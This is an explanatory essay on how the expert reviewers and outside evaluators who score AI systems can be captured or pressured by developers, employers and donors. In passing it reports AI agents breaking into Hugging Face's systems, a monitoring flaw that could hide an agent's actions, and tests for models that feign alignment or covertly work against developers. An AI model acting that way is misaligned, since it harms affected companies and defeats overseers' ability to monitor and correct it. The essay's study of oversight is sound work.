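# Capture and collusion among the expert reviewers who score AI systems

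## Who scores AI systems, and what capture means

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they could cause. Software can mark some of the tests, such as checking whether a piece of code runs, but much of the rest requires human judgement. For example, a doctor reads the medical advice a system gives, or a security specialist reads a company's account of its own safeguards. A reviewer is a person whose judgement becomes a score or finding about an AI system, and a reviewer pool is the group of people an evaluation draws its reviewers from.

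Customers use AI systems' scores to choose products, and investors use them to allocate money, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Regulators use them as evidence about systems whose abilities they cannot observe directly. The companies under test therefore have reason to care who the reviewers are. Capture is a lasting bias in a reviewer pool's judgements towards an interested party, whether or not anyone intended it or agreed to it. Collusion is an agreement to shape scores, either among reviewers or between reviewers and those they judge. AI evaluation has little data of its own on either, so much of the evidence comes from peer review, financial auditing, sports judging and grant panels.

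### The people who do the scoring

Some reviewers are salaried staff at an evaluation organisation, a body outside the developer that tests AI systems and reports on them. METR, an American non-profit, is one. Its staff reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed the risk of sabotage by its own systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. (Three of their co-authors work at METR.)

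Developers also hire professionals to write test items or grade answers. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. An AI model, GPT-4.1, can apply these criteria, so the physicians influence a HealthBench score mostly through the criteria they chose to write. To check the automatic grader, 186 of the 262 also marked answers by hand. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 yes-or-no judgements. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

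*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI recruited experts for its benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. OpenAI asked for at least four years in the occupation and a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Candidates then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one applicant in ten went on to write tasks for the full set. These experts averaged 14 years of experience, and every occupation had at least five, which implies at least 220 people. For the grading, OpenAI brought in additional experts, who compared unlabelled pieces of work.

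Other benchmark makers rely on companies that supply experts. The 256 experts who wrote and reviewed tasks for *APEX-Agents* (2026) came from the talent marketplace of one such company, Mercor. Vendors found the 49 experts for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) and vetted them with skill tests and interviews. An AI system conducted some of the interviews.

Governments employ reviewers too. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have run pilot tests with developers. Brundage and colleagues report that in a few collaborations, government institutes saw the model's written-out reasoning and the company's internal documents, which ordinary customers cannot see. Developers do not pay these reviewers, but their government employers have political interests.

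Finally, expert panels are small groups whose reputation is part of what the evaluation offers. Some publish their members' names, as the company Forum AI does for its panel. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions on difficult medical cases, relied on only six physicians for its reference scores.

### From the pool to the published number

Expert review of an AI system has five stages: choosing the pool of reviewers, assigning them items, scoring the items, combining the scores, and publishing the result. Influence can enter at any stage, and at every stage except scoring it can do so without a reviewer doing anything wrong.

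Whoever chooses the pool can bias it by preferring people who share a certain idea of good work. GDPval shows how this could happen without any bad intent. OpenAI's researchers first reviewed all the tasks themselves, then trained the experts who wrote consistently good ones as task reviewers. The best of these became lead reviewers, who promoted others from the same pool. This is a sensible way to maintain standards, but it can also spread one company's taste through a group of outsiders. These reviewers checked tasks and were not the graders who compared the models' work. Referrals can have a similar effect, because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, built its pool partly from referrals.

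The power to remove reviewers matters as much as the power to pick them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a comparison of two ways of scoring answers, put a separate team between the researchers and their 46 paid graders. The team handled recruitment and all contact, and could exclude graders only for reasons unrelated to either scoring method. It excluded one grader, and restoring that person's 14 reviews moved the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. This is about as good as such arrangements get, but one of the permitted reasons was low agreement with the other graders. In a pool that already leans one way, that rule would remove the graders who don't share that leaning.

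The next step is assigning items to reviewers. The six *AI Consilium* physicians received only cases in their own fields, and each case needed the viewpoint of three specialties. Matching by expertise is sensible, but on a panel of six it leaves few possible reviewers for each case, and an interested party who knew the panel could make a fair guess at who would review it. Someone who controlled the assignments could send a developer's weaker answers to the more lenient reviewers.

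Someone also decides which items reviewers can be assigned. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, experts graded answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers dropped every case with an aggregated score above 50%. This keeps the test hard, but it also selects for cases that those three models handled poorly, so another model with different weaknesses may find the remaining cases easier.

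Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this kind of influence into a formula:

weight of an item = its neutral weight + (openness to influence × the firm's lobbying effort × how far the item favours the firm)

Leaving an item out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the formula covers selection as well as weighting. It implies that a firm gains more from lobbying when more money or regulation depends on the score, and when the benchmark's designers are easier to sway. Esposito and Zhang do not measure how easy designers are to sway in practice. They think selection is the more common route, which seems right, since a missing item gives critics much less to object to than an odd weight does.

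When most people worry about bias, they think of the scoring itself. A reviewer who knows or guesses whose system wrote an answer can slightly raise a friend's score or lower a rival's. On any scale that leaves room for judgement, a single change like this looks like an opinion. Blind scoring, in which reviewers aren't told which developer's system produced the output, makes this harder, but it is less effective when the style of the answer reveals the system.

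The scores must then be combined into one number. In part of the question set of *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), two doctors rated each answer, and a tenth physician added ratings where they failed to reach consensus. The tenth physician therefore influenced only the disputed cases, where an interested party would most want an ally. Weighting the criteria creates another opening for influence. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, says that the people who wrote HealthBench's criteria weighted them without a transparent rationale. This criticism favors *GAPS*, which generates its own criteria automatically, but a reader who cannot see why one criterion counts for more than another cannot tell whether the reason is medical.

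Honest scores can still mislead at the last stage if someone chooses which of them to release. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents developers publish alongside a new model, sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and that developers can have a large say over the timing, scope and publication of tests that rely on non-public information. Documentation is also thin for human baselines, which are studies of how people perform on the tests that AI systems take. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 of them and judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons.

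### Conflict of interest, capture, collusion and honest disagreement

An affiliation is any tie of employment, money, ownership, kinship or collaboration between a reviewer and a party with a stake in the result. It is a conflict of interest if a reasonable outsider would expect it to sway the reviewer's judgement, whether or not it does, so a conflict does not imply that the scores are biased. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may have a conflict when they take payment from the developers they test or sell them other services. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which it also reports results, is a familiar example.

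GDPval shows why the distinction between strong and weak capture matters. OpenAI had a clear conflict of interest because it commissioned the grading and made four of the seven models that the graders compared with human work. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the human professional's or better. That result is hard to reconcile with strong capture. Weak capture remains possible, because nobody knows how far ahead Claude would have been if the graders had no link to OpenAI.

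Capture is a lasting bias in the reviewer pool as a whole. In studies of regulation, the word describes an agency that drifts into serving the industry it oversees, often without a bribe or even a conversation. The same could happen to a pool whose members have never spoken to each other, if they all learned the job at one company or if reviewers who gave low marks stopped getting invitations. Collusion requires an agreement, which may involve only a few reviewers. Two reviewers who promise to mark up each other's former employers for one round have colluded, even if the pool as a whole shows no lasting bias.

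Honest disagreement is common, and in a table of scores it can look much like capture or collusion. GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. In the HealthBench data, the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for an explanation of these splits and mostly didn't find one. Medical specialty hardly mattered, and removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The physicians tended to agree on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and to disagree on those in between.

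The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Evaluators could therefore reduce some disagreement by writing clearer items, though even this factor accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Treating a split panel as a sign of foul play would lead to false accusations against many doctors.

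### A model of a score

To tell favouritism from harshness or bad luck, it helps to break a score into parts:

score = quality of the item + reviewer's severity + affiliation effect (if tied) + noise

Severity is how harshly a reviewer scores regardless of whose work it is. Harsh reviewers get a negative number here and lenient ones a positive number. The affiliation effect is the extra score a reviewer gives a party they have ties to, beyond quality and severity. It is zero for reviewers without ties. Noise is everything else, from fatigue to a sincere difference of opinion about a particular answer. The residual is what remains of a score after subtracting quality and severity, so any favouritism has to show up there.

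HealthBench data give rough estimates of what drives variation in yes-or-no marks. The physician doing the marking accounted for 2.4% of the variance, so differences in severity mattered little. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to case-specific noise, but this is an overestimate. Their model has no term for the quality of the particular answer, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the noise alone. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no marks half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance within a case. The total variance was 0.18, so roughly three-fifths of it came from disagreement between physicians. These data can't show the affiliation effect, because they identify physicians only by anonymous codes and an outsider cannot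 look up who had worked for whom.

A small affiliation effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose 20 reviewers score two systems on a ten-point scale and that, on the merits, developer A's system would average 7.00 and its rival's 7.15. Five of the reviewers have ties to A, and each gives A's system 0.8 points more than it deserves. Those 4 extra points raise the 20-reviewer mean by 0.2. A's system now averages 7.20 and leads by 0.05, although three-quarters of the panel had no tie to A and everyone scored the rival fairly.

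In general, the shift in the mean score equals the share of reviewers with ties multiplied by the affiliation effect. With an effect of 0.8 points, four reviewers with ties would still have reversed this ranking by shifting the mean 0.16 points, but three would have shifted it only 0.12, which is not enough. If the five had also scored the rival 0.8 points lower, the gap would have moved by 0.4 points.

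Testing on more items does not remove a shift in the scores. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of one point, the average of 20 reviewers on one item has a standard error of about 0.22, enough to hide a shift of 0.2. Over 100 items, if the noise is independent from score to score, the standard error falls to about 0.02. The shift is still 0.2, so the extra data make the wrong ranking look certain.

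The problem would be worse if all 20 reviewers had ties to A. A's system would gain the full 0.8, and no untied reviewer would be left for comparison. Analysts can't observe quality directly and have to infer it from the scores, so they would mistake the reviewers' shared bias for quality.

### Why the pool is small

For the most advanced systems, it could be hard to find 20 reviewers of whom many fewer than five have ties, even with careful recruitment.

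Part of the reason is that the work gets harder as the models improve. Once every leading system answers a question correctly, the question no longer separates them, so a benchmark needs new items near the limit of what the systems can do. Esposito and Zhang argue that writing such items takes deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with the ways AI systems fail and some skill in designing tests. Few people have all of these. They call this group the "evaluative 1%", though the figure isn't literal.

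More than 1,000 professionals who took evaluation and training work through the platform micro1 earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50% in the upper quarter for difficulty and scarce credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, tasks in the hardest quarter paid about 28 percentage points more than those in the easiest. Micro1 sells this kind of labour, so it benefits if people believe good reviewers are scarce, and a pay gap on one platform is weak evidence of how many qualified people stay off it. The pattern is still what a shortage of the most qualified reviewers would produce.

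Expert time is expensive. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, puts the cost of human assessment at $5 to $10 per answer in recent work. GDPval's comparisons took over an hour each on average, and the published results use nine comparisons per task for each model across 220 tasks. That is 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly a working year of professional time.

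Some kinds of reviewer overlap more with the developers' own workforce than others. Physicians are numerous, and most will have no tie to an AI company except the fee for the evaluation. GDPval's industry experts had slightly closer ties, since their past employers included Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the graders compared models that included one from Google. Past employment at Google is perhaps a minor concern if the expert worked there as an accountant, for example.

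Much of the experience needed to judge a developer's safety claims can be gained only inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many experts with this experience hold shares in the developers, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Their compromise is to bar the lead auditor from holding a direct stake in the company under audit and to have everyone else on the team disclose what they own. Recent employees of a developer could join as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. Brundage and colleagues also want to widen the pool by training academics for the work, though they concede that this raises the question of people moving back and forth between auditing and industry. Experts cannot always remove the conflict by selling their shares, because many of the companies are still private and a former employee may have no quick way to sell before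 an audit.

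## How employers and AI developers can influence reviewers

A reviewer who is harsh about a developer's system can lose shares from an old job, payment, a future job with the developer and access to its systems. The developer can also decide how much of the reviewer's work the public gets to read. The reviewer's employer can pass the pressure on, because an evaluation organisation that loses a client may lose the posts that the client paid for. This pressure can work without threats, as long as reviewers can guess what they would lose by writing a harsh report.

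### Fees

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to compensate every outside assessor it works with, through direct payment or subsidised use of its models, though some decline. It also says that no payment depends on the result. This policy rules out a bonus for a good score but does not address whether results affect who gets the next contract.

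The next contract can matter more than the current fee. Suppose a developer renews an evaluator's yearly contract nine times out of ten. Each renewal is then worth ten years' fees on average, because it brings the chance of further renewals. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal from 90% to 70%, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.2 × 10, or two years' fees. An evaluation organisation in this position could lose the income that funds much of its payroll, while a freelance grader would lose some well-paid hours.

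Fees affect the choice of the pool first, since the developer decides whom to engage and whom to drop, and the scoring after that.

Some evaluators refuse payment from AI developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Developers have, however, given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. An evaluator that turns down fees must also find income elsewhere, for example from philanthropic donors, who may have interests of their own.

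### Shares and future jobs

A reviewer who kept shares in a developer after working there can lose money by criticizing its AI system. If the shares are worth $2 million and a critical report lowers their price by 1%, the reviewer loses $20,000. Most findings would not move the price, so the pressure is greatest when a finding could delay a product or frighten investors.

Owning shares in a developer can influence when reviewers publish as well as how they score. Reuters describes the leading developers as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. A reviewer with shares in such a company would gain from a lenient report, but might gain nearly as much from an honest one published after the listing.

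Anthropic now says that outside evaluators of the most advanced models should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. As Clubic reports it, the rule covers only the company under evaluation. A complete rule would also cover shares in competitors, which would give a reviewer a reason to be too harsh.

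A reviewer's hope of a future job is harder to detect, because it leaves no trace until someone makes an offer. Developers are the obvious employers for people who know how to test advanced models, so a reviewer has a potential offer to lose. The effect would show mostly in scoring, where a reviewer can settle a doubtful point in the developer's favour without feeling dishonest. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* for outside assessors admitted to its offices include a heading for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which are set times before a reviewer may work for a party they have judged.

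A developer can also try to buy the organisation that reviewers work for. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, and OpenAI has since engaged it as an assessor. A waiting period written for individuals might not cover the sale of their employer.

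### Control of access

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to study a model that anyone can download. METR lists its risk assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are downloadable, as "No company involvement" and its assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. An evaluator who loses a developer's goodwill may lose access to that developer's closed models, especially unreleased ones.

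Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know, whether or not anyone says so, that it comes at a cost. A developer that controls access influences the choice of the pool by deciding who gets in, and the assignment of items by deciding which models and records the evaluators see.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 gives the clearest evidence that this dependence can affect a report. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine its records of the attack. The researchers planned one two-day visit but ended up making three visits, totaling six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after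 pointing out gaps.

METR and Redwood said they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that the possibility of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

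The researchers are admitting to an unusual kind of influence. They were worried about access for the whole field, and a rule against personal gain would not address that motive. They judged that some restraint now would allow more scrutiny later, and they may well be right. But readers of the report still can't tell how much restraint they exercised.

A short access period can also weaken reviewers' work. Mother Jones quotes the researchers as saying they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" because there was so much material, and that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. More days on site would have given the researchers more time to check the agents' output, though they would not have removed the problem.

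### Control of publication

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 allow evaluators to use their work for non-commercial research and academic publication if they first submit it to OpenAI for review and written approval. OpenAI defines confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the work that evaluators produce with them, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. An evaluator who can't get approval may be unable to publish months of work, and one who publishes anyway risks a claim for breach of contract.

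A developer with the power to approve reports before publication could substantially raise the average published score. Suppose several evaluators honestly score a system that deserves a 50, and their scores scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 10. If the developer approves only the reports with scores above 50, the published scores will average about 58. An analyst who sees only those scores would overrate the system by about 8 points and could not trace the error to any reviewer. The contract excerpts show that OpenAI had this power, but they are not evidence that it blocked a report over an unwelcome score.

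Redaction is milder because it can remove some of the evidence for a conclusion without removing the conclusion itself. Its effect depends largely on whether the evaluator may say that something is missing. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each had a researcher inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. The summary did report serious flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, so OpenAI evidently did not use its rights to hide the main finding.

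### FrontierMath

The development of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath involved a fee, control of access and a limit on disclosure. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, describes the arrangements in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and agreed terms with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 advanced problems.

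Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's later announcement of its o3 model. Epoch AI then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them didn't know. OpenAI shares responsibility for the delay in telling the public, but Epoch AI alone was responsible for not telling the contributors. Those contributors lost the chance to decide whether to work on a developer's benchmark. Their ignorance may have had one benefit, since they couldn't write problems to suit a sponsor without knowing who it was.

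OpenAI owned all the problems and had the questions and solutions for all of them except a hold-out set, a group of problems kept back for independent checks. Epoch AI could test any developer's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. Competitors' models would therefore be tested on problems that OpenAI could study in advance. When Epoch AI published its account, it was still finalising the hold-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions.

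Epoch AI acknowledged that its communication with contributors "should have been more systematic and transparent", but did not explicitly apologize. It contacted the mathematicians individually and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. It also promised to disclose sponsorship publicly without being asked.

Epoch AI's own account shows that the disclosure was late, but it contains no evidence that OpenAI's access distorted a score. For that to happen, OpenAI would have had to use the problems or solutions in developing a model, for example by training on them or choosing the model version that did best on them.

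The hold-out set offers a partial check, because a model that had learned the solutions should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI never had. But the set has only 50 problems. If a model solves about a quarter of all the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on the hold-out set and on the other 250. The hold-out problems might also be harder, so Epoch AI would need to check whether other developers' models showed the same gap. And because OpenAI had the questions, it could in principle have worked out the answers itself.

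### The pledges of September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, the leading developers promised outsiders much more access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve models more slowly. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

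Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Later that month it published seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One gives the developer time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that a criminal could exploit, but it also gives the developer some control over when bad news appears.

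In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators were discussing whether lab employees should watch the embedded teams at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

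Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It did reserve the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October, so both accounts may be accurate for different dates.

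OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This would give evaluators more freedom than the contract excerpts of November 2025, which required written approval before any publication. It also differs from the terms of the summer pilot, under which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its account of the talks, but OpenAI's earlier documents make it quite believable that the company demanded control.

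The White House AI accord that both companies signed in late September lists independent evaluation as one of its four measures, but it doesn't say how the reviews should work. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter that set out minimum conditions for evaluators, but the letter wasn't binding. The terms therefore depended on what each evaluator could negotiate with the company it was going to judge.

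### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises the four conditions Anthropic published on 15 October for evaluators of the most advanced models. Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test fails, for instance because a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must be economically and operationally independent of the company. Their access must extend to how the company trained the models and how its safeguards work, and they must be free to publish their observations without prior restrictions.

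Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the information they receive.

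METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. These rights are far stronger than those in OpenAI's 2025 contract.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

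SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Because the company under review makes that decision, SecureBio has a reason to be agreeable even if it isn't paid, although starting with a small job is a normal way to build trust.

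Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that METR works at Anthropic by invitation, so Anthropic can send METR away if it dislikes the findings, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

A separate METR project gives some idea of how redaction works in practice. On 5 November, METR published an analysis finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing for a stock-market listing and whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this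 made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. METR still published its main finding, but readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on developers' employees being willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him orally it was firing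 him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when.

Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

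OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not publish details. The three had urged OpenAI's safety leadership in writing to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

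Outsiders can't tell which account is true because OpenAI hasn't given details, though a company may have good legal reasons to keep quiet about a personnel matter. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever side is right. An employee who has heard both stories may well decide that talking freely to an evaluator is risky. The evaluator then misses the warning that would have pointed to the right record, and may never learn there was one. Protecting only reviewers would not help, because it is the employee who could lose a job.

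### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced its own embedded programme, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In practice, the access differs between assessors.

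Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would catch them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions, which may cover the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. The promise is useful but hard to enforce, because OpenAI could often give a legitimate reason for removing a damaging detail. Information that matters for judging a model's risk can also be a trade secret.

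Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If other employees approach the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo cannot report what the engineer said. It can still report that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

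Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the non-profit research lab will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for conflicts is reasonable, but it lets OpenAI influence who reviews it.

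Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish results about such models, which the public has no other way to examine. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will tell the public which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

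METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which is a fair description because the assessment mainly serves the company being assessed.

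Critics said the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine.

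OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessments, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

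The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and METR's six staff at Anthropic have much wider access than any of OpenAI's four assessors has described. OpenAI has a stronger case when it calls the programme a first phase, since even a narrow assessment can find real flaws, as the summer pilot did. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader and deeper access, but have not yet settled the details.

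## How donors can influence evaluators

Many evaluation organisations that refuse developers' money rely on donations, and donors who give large sums can change what an evaluator does without giving it instructions. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund big charitable projects. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million of the roughly $38 million that donors gave for a joint project with RAND, a research organisation. In August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

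### How a grant shapes an evaluator's work

Donors most obviously influence which questions evaluators ask. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, invited proposals for tests of what AI agents can do. Its main worry was harm on the scale of billions of lives. It later reported that testers had used several of the resulting benchmarks to test advanced models before release. Its examples include LAB-Bench, on biology research, and Cybench, on hacking, which the British and American government institutes used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

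A donor who worried more about discrimination in hiring would have paid for different tests, and the public would now know more about such discrimination and less about hacking. Even if evaluators scored every test honestly, the results as a whole would still reflect the donor's priorities.

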